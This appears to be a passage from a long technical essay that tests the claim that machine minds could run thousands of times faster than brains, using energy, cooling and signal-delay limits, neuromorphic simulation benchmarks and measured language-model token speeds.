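If a machine used as much energy on each neural step as a brain does, running it 300 times faster than a brain would take 300 times the brain's 20 watts, or 6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles use. Running it a million times faster would take 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 American homes.

Current AI chips are less efficient. An H100 uses 700 watts to do 10^15 operations per second, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If the machine updates a connection only when a spike arrives, one chip can in principle do all the arithmetic for a brain at human speed. If it updates every connection 100 times per subjective second, it needs 100 chips and 70 kilowatts. Newer chips do perhaps twice as much work per joule, which would reduce the 70 kilowatts to about 35.

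| Speedup s | Maximum width | Power at the brain's efficiency | AI chips, updates only for spikes | AI chips, 100 updates a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 km | 20 W | 700 W | 70 kW |
| 300 | 1 km | 6 kW | 210 kW | 21 MW |
| 10,000 | 30 m | 200 kW | 7 MW | 700 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 m | 20 MW | 700 MW | 70 GW |

The chip figures understate the energy a chip uses because they cover only arithmetic. An H100 uses roughly 60 picojoules to read a 16-bit number from its main memory, almost ninety times as much as it uses for one operation. Even on the chip, sending one bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 0.1 picojoules, five times as much as the brain uses for a synaptic event. An efficient machine would therefore store each connection strength next to the circuit that uses it.

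A faster mind draws more power but finishes sooner, so at a fixed energy per step, a subjective year takes the same energy at any speed. At the brain's efficiency, that is 175 kilowatt-hours, or about $18 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The two chip designs would use about $610 and $61,000 worth of electricity per subjective year. Even the highest figure is within the range of a professional salary, so the power bill is less of an obstacle than the power draw suggests. The chips themselves would cost far more than the electricity.

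### Getting the heat out

Removing the heat is a harder problem. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a ball that loses heat only by radiating it from its surface. The ball's maximum radius would be 2 kilometres at the brain's power density, but 29 centimetres at 100 watts per cubic centimetre. Both figures assume a surface at 3,600 kelvin, hot enough to melt nearly everything. At about 100 degrees Celsius, near the limit for ordinary chips, the maximum radii are 22 centimetres and 0.03 millimetres.

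A fast machine therefore needs coolant flowing through its interior. At s = 1,000,000, a ball 30 centimetres across would produce 20 megawatts even if it were as efficient as the brain. That is 7,000 watts per square centimetre of surface, slightly more than the Sun's surface emits. Water flowing at 95 litres per second could carry this heat away if it warmed by 50 degrees. If channels took up half of the ball, the water would have to move at about 4 metres per second, which is conceivable. At the efficiency of current chips, it would have to move at 140 metres per second or more, and no pump could force it through such fine channels at that speed.

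Spreading the components out makes cooling easier but lengthens the signal paths. It is possible to combine the two limits in one formula. Let P be the power the machine would need at human speed, and let q be the heat that the cooling system can remove per cubic metre. At speedup s, the machine produces P × s of heat in a ball no wider than 300 kilometres divided by s, so the highest possible speedup satisfies

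P × s = q × (π/6) × (300,000 m ÷ s)³.

Solving for s gives

s = (q × (π/6) × (300,000 m)³ ÷ P)^(1/4).

A liquid-cooled rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and fills about 1.4 cubic metres, so q is about 85 kilowatts per cubic metre. The formula gives s = 88,000 for a machine as efficient as the brain, 36,000 for AI chips that respond only to spikes, and 11,000 for AI chips that update every connection 100 times a second. In the last case, the machine would be a solid ball of racks 26 metres across and would draw 800 megawatts.

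The speedup grows only with the fourth root of efficiency, so the first machine, which is 3,500 times more efficient than the last, is only about eight times faster. A real machine would also need space for pipes and repairs. If racks filled only a tenth of the ball, the speedup would fall by a factor of 1.8.

Distance and heat therefore allow the 10,000-fold speedup of Yudkowsky and Soares, even with today's cooling, if somebody builds chips without the memory delays of current ones. A millionfold speedup is much harder because, even at the brain's efficiency, it would take about 17,000 times as much cooling per cubic metre as the racks provide. It would come within reach of present cooling only if the machine were as efficient as the brain and could also tolerate delays equivalent to Sandberg's 100 milliseconds. Tolerating those delays would raise every result of the formula about 23-fold.

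### Why clock rates stopped rising

Until about 2004, chipmakers could raise clock rates without overheating their chips because they followed a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. When they made transistors 30 per cent smaller in each dimension, they also lowered the voltage by 30 per cent. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance, which also fell by 30 per cent, times the square of the voltage. Each switch therefore used 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, as much energy. Smaller transistors could also switch about 1.4 times as often, and twice as many fit into the same area. Multiplying a third by 1.4 and by 2 gives roughly 1, so each new generation of chips ran faster but produced no more heat per square millimetre.

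The rule stopped working as voltages approached one volt. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Lowering voltages much further would have wasted more energy than it saved. At a fixed voltage, shrinking components by another 30 per cent and raising the clock rate 1.4-fold would have doubled the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers instead kept clock rates almost constant and used the additional transistors for parallel work.

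Raising the clock rate of an existing chip takes disproportionately more power for a similar reason. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and power rises with the clock rate times the square of the voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the speed takes eight times the power, because the chip does twice as many operations per second and each one uses four times as much energy. The table of power requirements is based on a constant energy per step, so it understates the power needed for any speedup that comes from faster clocks.

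### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to leave the cell as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Sandberg puts it at 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

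Present hardware uses far more energy than this limit. A multiplier with 20,000 transistors contains about 5,000 logic gates, and if each gate erased one bit per multiplication, the minimum would be 1.5 × 10^-17 joules. The H100 uses almost 50,000 times as much per operation. In practice, a circuit also has to resist random thermal disturbances that can flip bits. Sandberg explains that the chance of a flip falls exponentially with the energy barrier between a bit's two states. Reducing the chance to about one in 10^15 takes a barrier some 50 times higher than Landauer's minimum. Circuits that lose this energy at every switch could still be about a thousand times more efficient than the H100.

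Bostrom mentions an estimate that synaptic spikes release more than a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires. Dividing the brain's 20,000 attojoules per synaptic event by Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit gives about seven million, which is consistent with the estimate. But a synaptic event also transports a signal and adjusts its strength, so the brain's room for improvement may be much smaller.

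Landauer's limit would matter for extremely dense and fast machines. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre that erases each one 10^15 times a second. Even at the theoretical minimum, it would produce 2.8 million watts of heat per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

A reversible computer avoids the minimum by never erasing anything. For example, it can add two numbers as long as it keeps one of them, since subtracting that number from the sum recovers the other. Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer must erase bits to correct errors, and usually to interact with the outside world. The bigger drawback for the speed argument is that reversible circuits save energy by running slowly. In an example from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, slowing a machine to 3 per cent of its full speed cuts its heat output to a thousandth, so each operation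 takes about a thirtieth of the energy. Reversible computing is therefore much more attractive for very large machines that can run slowly than for fast ones.

### Is the brain slow because it saves energy?

Some critics of the speed argument think the brain's slowness is a good design for an animal. The brain spreads its 20 watts over an enormous, slow memory, and they argue that this yields more intelligence for the same energy than a smaller, faster memory would. Low voltages also save energy. According to Shainline and colleagues, neurons operate at about 70 millivolts, compared with about one volt for semiconductors. Charging the same component to one volt takes about 200 times as much energy as charging it to 70 millivolts.

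The food an animal can find also limits how fast its brain can run. The human brain uses around a fifth of the body's energy at rest. At the same efficiency, a brain that ran 300 times faster would need about 124,000 kilocalories a day, enough to feed fifty people. Natural selection would be unlikely to favour such a brain, even if neurons could work that fast.

This explains well why brains are slow, but it doesn't show that machines have to be. A company can supply 6 kilowatts from an ordinary electrical connection, and data centres already use many megawatts. The critics are right that higher speed takes more energy, so engineers cannot assume that faster components would do the brain's work with as little energy as the brain uses. But a machine that needs a thousand times as much energy per thought could still be worth running if its thoughts are valuable enough.

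Some defenders treat power density as a better measure of potential speed than clock rate. A bare H100 chip produces about 1,100 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.014, a ratio of nearly 80,000. They argue that once a machine can think as well as a person at any speed, hardware with such a high power density will soon make it think thousands of times faster. But chips need more energy than a brain for the same work, by a factor of 35 to 3,500 in the two designs above. Dividing the ratio by that factor leaves an advantage of between 20 and 2,200. The comparison also leaves out the space needed for cooling, and a full rack of Blackwell chips has only about six times the power density of a brain.

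Even an owner with plenty of power would have to choose between faster minds and more minds. At the brain's efficiency, 20 megawatts could run one mind at s = 1,000,000, about 3,300 minds at s = 300, or a million minds at human speed. All three would produce the same number of subjective years per day. If faster hardware uses more energy per step, as it does in today's chips, the slower minds would get more done in total. Extreme speed would then make sense only for work that slower minds could not divide among themselves, or when the owner needed the answer immediately.

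## Brain simulations and neuron-like chips: how fast they run

Several research groups have measured the speed of machines they built to imitate networks of neurons. These measurements are the most direct evidence about premises 2 and 3, that a mind could run on electronic parts and that it would keep much of their speed. Small networks of artificial neurons run up to 10,000 times faster than living ones, but simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have run slower than a brain.

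Researchers usually report a real-time factor, which is the time a machine takes divided by the biological time it reproduces. A machine that needs 0.05 seconds to reproduce one second of neural activity has a factor of 0.05 and runs at 20 times biological speed. None of these machines thinks, so the real-time factor measures how fast they reproduce neural activity, not the speedup s of a mind.

### Circuits that behave like neurons

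The fastest machines imitate neurons with physical circuits instead of calculating their behaviour. In BrainScaleS, a family of chips from research groups in Heidelberg and Dresden, each neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage rises and falls like the voltage across a neuron's membrane. After an input, a typical model neuron returns to rest over about 20 milliseconds, while the circuit does so in about 2 microseconds. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) attributes the machine's speed to these shorter time constants, which come from the properties of its transistors and capacitors.

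BrainScaleS-1 has 384 chips on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across, which together hold nearly 200,000 neuron circuits and about 44 million synapses. It typically runs at 10,000 times biological speed, although *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a 10,000-fold speedup possible with existing transistors, and BrainScaleS-1 reaches that figure with a manufacturing process from 1999.

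Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a model of a small piece of cortex on the wafer for 53 minutes, simulating 368 days of activity. The model's neurons still fired at rates comparable to those in a conventional simulation.

To fit on the wafer, the model had to shrink from about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. Each neuron circuit accepts only 224 inputs, so the user has to join several circuits to make one neuron with thousands of inputs. If every neuron had the maximum of 14,336 inputs, the wafer would hold only 3,072 neurons. The wafer can also run out of wiring, so that some of a model's synapses have to be left out. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) analyses this loss, which depends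 on the model's size and density and on the software that lays it out.

The network did not learn during these runs. BrainScaleS-1 has synapses that can change strength, but according to *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) they follow a rather inflexible rule based on the relative timing of spikes. BrainScaleS-2 adds a small processor to each chip, which users can program with other learning rules. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that BrainScaleS-2 runs at 1,000 times biological speed. This system is the better evidence that learning can also be fast, but a single chip has only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses.

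The time needed to prepare an experiment can cancel the wafer's speed advantage. Schmidt and colleagues needed about a minute to load a network. After that, changing its inputs and connection strengths and running it for ten seconds of biological time took about ten seconds in all, of which the neural activity took only a millisecond. The wafer is therefore much faster than biology only when it runs for a long time without interruption.

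### One square millimetre of cortex

Digital simulations calculate the state of every neuron at a series of short time steps. Their standard test is the cortical microcircuit, a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, and *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives its size as 77,169 neurons and around 300 million synapses. The model uses very simple point neurons, which have no dendrites or other parts. Each one keeps a running total of its inputs, which gradually leaks away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The connections between neurons don't change through learning.

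One second of this model's activity took several minutes to simulate in 2014. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review how quickly that changed. In 2018 the model ran 20 times slower than biology on SpiNNaker. That machine was designed to simulate neurons in real time using steps of one millisecond, but the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly. A year later, better software allowed the same kind of chip to run the model at exactly biological speed. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, then ran it faster than real time on a single conventional computer.

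The fastest full-size run in the 2025 review reached 20 times biological speed in 2023. It used neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Senk and colleagues extrapolate from past progress and think specialised hardware could plausibly reach 100 times biological speed.

Some of the fast simulations use a shortcut that an emulation could not. For example, an IBM-built cluster ran the model at four times biological speed without storing its synapses. It regenerated each connection from a random seed whenever it needed one, which works because the model's connections are random and never change. A person's connections hold what that person has learned, so an emulation would have to store them.

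### A fly's brain

Real brains have less regular wiring than the microcircuit. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses between the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections, and fitted the network onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips. These chips contain many small processors that each have their own memory and exchange messages only when a neuron fires.

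In one experiment, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and activity spread to a few hundred others. The chips took 54 milliseconds to simulate one second of this activity with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and 12 milliseconds with time steps of one millisecond. They therefore ran at 19 and 81 times biological speed.

But only 0.3 per cent of the fly's neurons were active. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at random instead, the chips had far more messages to deliver. With the shorter steps, the chips ran at 3.6 times biological speed when each neuron fired once a second, roughly the likely average in human cortex. At five spikes a second they barely matched biological speed, and at 40 they were almost six times slower than that.

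The fly model doesn't learn either, and its compact size depends on that. Many connections have the same strength, so Wang and colleagues let them share entries in memory. If the model learned, each connection would need its own entry. A storage scheme without sharing took 20 chips, and the researchers still had to cut the number of inputs to the busiest neurons.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a study of a worm's nervous system, calls the fly result strong evidence that such chips are becoming capable of biologically realistic simulation at this scale. This is fair for the wiring, but Wang and colleagues checked the firing rates against another simulation of the same simplified model, not against a living fly. The agreement shows that the chips run the model correctly, but doesn't show whether the model itself is right.

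### Simulations as large as a human brain

In 2012 researchers at IBM simulated 530 billion very simple neurons with 137 trillion synapses on one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. Each second of simulated activity took about 1,500 seconds to compute. A later model, Digital Brain, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, but only about a twentieth as many synapses, at 47.8 trillion. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, according to *CerebroSim* (2026).

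*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes human-scale simulations as feasibility tests with simplified biology. These simulations don't copy any particular person's brain, because nobody has the necessary map. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked the reconstruction of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

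| System | Size | Neurons | Learning in these runs | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1, reduced microcircuit | 7,712 neurons, 2.4 million synapses | Analogue point neurons | None | 10,000 times |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 neurons, 131,072 synapses | Analogue | Programmable | 1,000 times |
| neuroAIx, full microcircuit | 77,169 neurons, 300 million synapses | Point neurons | None | 20 times |
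| Loihi 2, fly brain | 140,000 neurons, 15 million merged connections | Point neurons | None | 0.2 to 81 times, depending on activity and step length |
| IBM supercomputer, 2012 | 530 billion neurons, 137 trillion synapses | Very simple point neurons | None | About 1/1,500 |

The rows use different hardware and models, so the fall in speed from top to bottom does not establish a general rule. But some obstacles to speed arise only in larger networks.

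### Why larger networks run slower

The speed of a digital simulation depends on two times:

speed relative to biology = biological time covered by one step ÷ time the machine takes for one step.

neuroAIx covers 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, per step. It runs at 20 times biological speed, so it takes 5 microseconds for each one. An earlier estimate in the dispute over spikes gave s = 500 by allowing a purpose-built machine 100 nanoseconds per update. The best measured machine takes 50 times longer than that, mostly because its neurons have to communicate.

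Each simulation step includes a fixed delay that extra hardware can't shorten. For example, a graphics processor loses at least 2.5 microseconds each time it starts a new piece of work. One of the programs that Senk and colleagues review starts four pieces of work per step, which takes 10 microseconds and limits it to ten times biological speed. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the number of instructions that have to run one after another limits the speed of a small network, while the time needed to pass spikes between neurons limits a large one.

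A network too large for one computer has to send spikes over cables and switches. At 100 times biological speed, a step lasts one microsecond. On InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers, a message takes 5 microseconds with an older version and half a microsecond with a modern one. Larger machines also need longer routes. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a flat grid of chips that engineers could keep extending until its latency became unacceptable. With a hundred times as many chips, a message crossing such a grid makes about ten times as many hops. Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 areas of a monkey's visual cortex, each an adapted microcircuit, still runs much slower than real time.

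Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time requires about 10^14 operations per second, which a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra processor can deliver. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and each processor has only 288 gigabytes, so it requires four to seven processors.

The processor reads about eight trillion bytes a second, so reading its whole memory takes 36 milliseconds. If synapses fill the memory and each neuron fires once a second, the processor has to read every synapse once per biological second, which limits it to about 28 times biological speed. At ten spikes a second, the limit is below three times biological speed. Spreading the network over more processors, each with part of its memory empty, would raise this limit, but the processors would have to exchange more messages.

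Analogue chips avoid some of these problems. Every neuron has its own circuit and every synapse stores its own strength, so a network that fills the wafer runs as fast as one that uses a small part of it. Networks that need more than one wafer are harder to run at full speed. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the links that carry spikes on and off BrainScaleS-1. Each chip has 512 neurons and can send at most 25 million spikes a second off the wafer. At 10,000 times biological speed, a neuron that fires five times per biological second fires 50,000 times per real second, so 512 of them produce 25.6 million spikes a second, slightly more than the link can carry.

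Delays between chips also matter more at higher speeds. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes linked chips that pass a spike from one to another in less than 1.3 microseconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, that corresponds to less than 1.3 milliseconds in a brain, about the delay of a synapse, but at 10,000 times it would correspond to up to 13 milliseconds, longer than a whole neural step.

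### What biological detail costs

More detailed neuron models need more computation and memory. Zanichelli and colleagues give estimates for point neurons and for neurons divided into five compartments, each with its own voltage. For a mouse, the estimates range from 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second for each neuron, about a thirteenfold difference, while memory only doubles, from 15 to 30 kilobytes.

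*CerebroSim* describes a much more detailed model, a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons whose electrical behaviour follows the biology closely. It used 145,728 computers, so each handled only about 62 neurons, whereas Digital Brain put about 6 million simple neurons on each graphics processor. The comparison shows that detailed models can need far more hardware per neuron, but it doesn't measure the effect of detail alone, because the hardware differs and the Fugaku team may have used more computers than it needed in order to gain speed.

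Learning adds computation because a machine must update its synapses as well as read them. Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024), in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, say complex learning rules, elaborate neuron shapes and long running times all make simulations demanding. Senk and colleagues expect slow processes such as long-term learning to lengthen simulations of the microcircuit, and say researchers still cannot study these processes in larger models. Schmidt and colleagues think learning would increase the advantage of analogue chips over digital simulations, because the circuits at each synapse can do much of the extra work in parallel.

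Parallel hardware can handle most of the extra work in a more detailed simulation, but if the detail requires shorter time steps, the machine has to run more of them in sequence. If each step still took 5 microseconds to compute, shortening the simulated step from 100 microseconds to one would slow neuroAIx from 20 times biological speed to one-fifth of biological speed.

### An engineering gap or missing biology?

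Artificial neurons can run thousands of times faster than living ones, and BrainScaleS-1 has run thousands of them at once at such speeds. Nobody has reached these speeds with a simulation of a whole human brain, or of any brain at a level of detail known to be enough for thought. People who accept both points still disagree about what the obstacles are.

On the more optimistic view, only engineering limits how far these machines can be scaled up without slowing down. A machine with one circuit per neuron keeps its speed as it grows, as long as the links between circuits can carry signals fast enough. BrainScaleS-1 uses a chip manufacturing process from 1999, and newer processes could fit far more synapses onto a wafer.

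With the existing design, matching the brain's 10^15 synapses would take about 23 million wafers. A complete wafer module measures 50 by 50 by 15 centimetres, so even packed with no gaps, the modules would fill a ball 118 metres across. The earlier formula for signal delays limits a machine of that width to a speedup of about 2,500. This limit does not account for power, which could reach 45 gigawatts. With smaller modules, a machine half as wide could be twice as fast. Such a project would be extremely expensive with present hardware, but the calculation reveals no physical barrier to running simple neurons at high speed on this scale.

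The more sceptical view is that simple neurons may be the wrong thing to build. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which reproduces it through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

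Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it has a complete and verified map of connections, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. They also ask for a time resolution of microseconds or better. None of the fast systems comes close to meeting these requirements. They add that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that experts disagree about whether it would have to include individual molecules.

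The sceptics are right that the speed of BrainScaleS cannot simply be transferred to an emulation, but most of the details it leaves out would not make an emulation slow. Hormones and many neuromodulators act over seconds or longer, and connections also grow and are pruned slowly, so a machine would need to update them only rarely. Including these processes would require more memory and circuits, and make it much harder to find out what to build, but would add few serial steps.

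Fast processes inside the neuron are the more serious threat to the speed advantage, but simulating them doesn't require a machine to communicate across its whole width at every step. In one of their conventional simulations of the fly, Wang and colleagues updated each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds but exchanged spikes only every millisecond, because a spike took 1.8 milliseconds to reach its target anyway. A chip could simulate finer detail in the same way, taking many short steps locally between exchanges. If each step covered one microsecond of biological time and took 100 nanoseconds to compute, the chip would run at ten times biological speed. At 10 nanoseconds per step, it would run at 100 times. The need for such short steps could therefore remove most, but not all, of the 10,000-fold advantage. The advantage would disappear only if each step took longer to compute than the biological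 time it covered, as when simulating individual atoms.

Experiments on small animals could narrow this range. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which details a model must include to behave like the animal. If point neurons with a few slow chemical signals were enough, the BrainScaleS figures would be a reasonable guide to the speed of an emulation. If the models failed without microsecond processes in every branch of every neuron, a speedup of 10 or 100 times would be a better guess than 10,000.

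## How fast today's AI systems think

Language models already write programs, answer exam questions and draft reports, so we can time them on real intellectual work. They write one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Most of the leading models write 50 to 150 tokens a second at the standard price, and one reaches 750 on special hardware. Even at 50 tokens a second, a model writes nearly twenty times as fast as a good typist. The advantage is often smaller on whole tasks, because a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

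### From clock cycles to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued against inferring a machine's thinking speed from its clock rate. A clock cycle of about a nanosecond, he wrote, is far too short for any useful piece of a language model's work. The basic operation of such a model is matrix multiplication, which combines a large set of inputs with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Nvidia's A100 chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles, for even a very small multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep the whole chip busy.

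Each token has to pass through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications in a row:

time per token = 100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip produces 50 tokens a second in each conversation. It can work on many conversations at once, but within each one it must finish one token before starting the next. More chips would therefore increase throughput without reducing latency.

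Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and that a leading model needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. By these estimates, a computer with the brain's capacity could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He preferred to compare minds by total computation.

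This conclusion goes too far because the brain's total computation is a poor guide to how long a person takes to answer, which is what the speed argument is about. Critics also replied that a neuron's 10-millisecond step is no more a complete thought than a clock cycle is, so Erdil's complaint applies to both sides of the usual ratio.

Comparing a neural step with a matrix multiplication is fairer, since both combine many inputs at once. At 50 tokens a second, Erdil's model does 10,000 multiplications in a row every second, while a brain has time for 100 to 200 neural steps. By this measure, the model is 50 to 100 times faster per step. That is far less than the ten-million-fold ratio of clock rates to firing rates, and well below the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible.

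An engineer who designs AI hardware replied that Erdil's figure described chips that reuse the same circuits for many weights. A machine with a separate multiplier for each of 175 billion weights might run a million times faster than a brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100. Erdil answered that a machine with 10^15 multipliers, one for each connection in a brain, would be over a kilometre wide. Light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, 300 times the thousand steps a second that the engineer attributed to the brain. The earlier formula for signal delays also gives s = 300 for a machine one kilometre wide. The engineer proposed giving each layer its own cluster of chips, which would help if most signals had to reach only the next cluster.

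### Speeds in 2025 and 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is still close to what many customers get at the standard price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, at 52.8 tokens a second. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the best independent source, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58 to 79 tokens a second and Claude Opus 5.5 at 79 to 97, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for.

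Companies also sell faster access to the same models. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers who pay extra can get up to 2.5 times the usual tokens per second with no loss of ability. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives the standard speed of Claude Opus 4.6 as 68.2 tokens per second, so its fast mode would reach up to about 170.

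The largest gain for a leading model came in August 2026. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026) says the model has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version. The 750-token figure is a maximum reported by the companies that sell the service, not an independent measurement.

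At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, a fifteenth of Erdil's 20 milliseconds. His estimate is therefore for running a model economically on ordinary AI chips, not a limit on how fast a model can run. By his own figures, if all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write 1,100 tokens a second.

Smaller models run faster still. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (August 2025) reported Cerebras's claim that it ran gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, at about 3,000 tokens a second. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives speeds of up to 3,431 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on hardware from Groq, a rival of Cerebras, and 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras's newest machine. These are peak figures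 for particular machines. Artificial Analysis lists gpt-oss-120B at 215 to 251 tokens a second, Gemma 4 31B at 36 to 62 and Llama 3.3 70B at 92.

The fastest model on its list, Celeris-1, wrote 1,663 tokens a second, and K2 Horizon came next with 681. About ten days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* had listed them at 1,521 and 1,109, so the speed of a service can change by more than a third while the model's name stays the same.

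These very fast models do not yet match the best ones in quality. K2 Horizon scores 18 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, which combines ten tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores up to 58. Celeris-1 has no score. Since s compares thinking of equal quality, a fast model that makes more mistakes isn't evidence of a high speedup on difficult work.

### What limits the speed

On ordinary chips, the main limit on speed is how fast they can read memory. To write one token for one user with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, an H100 chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds at a little over three trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic for that token takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip spends over 99 per cent of its time waiting for weights and can write at most 48 tokens a second for that user.

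If eight chips share the work, each reads only an eighth of the weights, which takes 2.6 milliseconds. But the chips also have to exchange results as they go through the layers. Suppose the model has 80 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take 10 microseconds each. The exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds, for a total of 4.2 milliseconds per token. That is about 240 tokens a second, five times as fast as one chip. Even with unlimited chips, the exchanges would limit the model to 625 tokens a second. In practice, the exchanges also take longer as more chips are added, and Cerebras points out that at some stage an extra chip makes the model slower.

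Cerebras avoids many of these exchanges by using an entire silicon wafer as a single chip. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 small processors, which together can read 21,000 trillion bytes a second. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a group of consecutive layers. The first wafer passes its results to the second, and so on until the last one produces a token.

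A WSE-3 can read its whole memory in about two microseconds. Even if the model filled 50 wafers, reading every weight would take about 0.1 milliseconds of the 1.3 that each token takes. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent working through the layers in order and moving results within and between wafers. Memory thousands of times faster than an H100's therefore speeds up the model by much less than a thousandfold.

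Designers can also reduce the work for each token. K2 Horizon uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion weights at a time, as its full name, 375B A23B, indicates. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first mistake. If the large model accepts an average of three tokens per pass, it needs a third as many passes through its layers. Mercury, one of the fastest models in the Artificial Analysis comparison, drafts many tokens together and improves them over several passes. These methods reduce the serial depth of the text as a whole, which faster hardware alone cannot do.

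A language model reads much faster than it writes, because all the tokens of a user's request are available at once and the model can process them in parallel. Cerebras has announced a joint system with Nvidia that splits the two tasks. Nvidia's chips, which are good at parallel work, read the request, and Cerebras wafers write the answer.

### The price of speed

Chips that serve one user at a time waste most of their capacity. A chip can use each weight it reads for hundreds of conversations, but the slowest part of the work then sets the speed for the whole group. Each conversation also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chip must reread for every token.

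In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) calculates the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed for an imagined model with ten trillion weights on 1,000 specialised chips. If each chip serves 440 conversations, 440,000 copies of the model can run at once, each writing 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips serves ten conversations, only 1,000 copies can run, but each writes 1,350 tokens a second.

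The fast copies are 30 times faster, but together they write 1.35 million tokens a second, compared with 19.8 million for the slow ones, so each token from a fast copy uses almost 15 times as much hardware time. Dean assumes that the ten chips in a group lose no time exchanging data, so the real figure would be higher.

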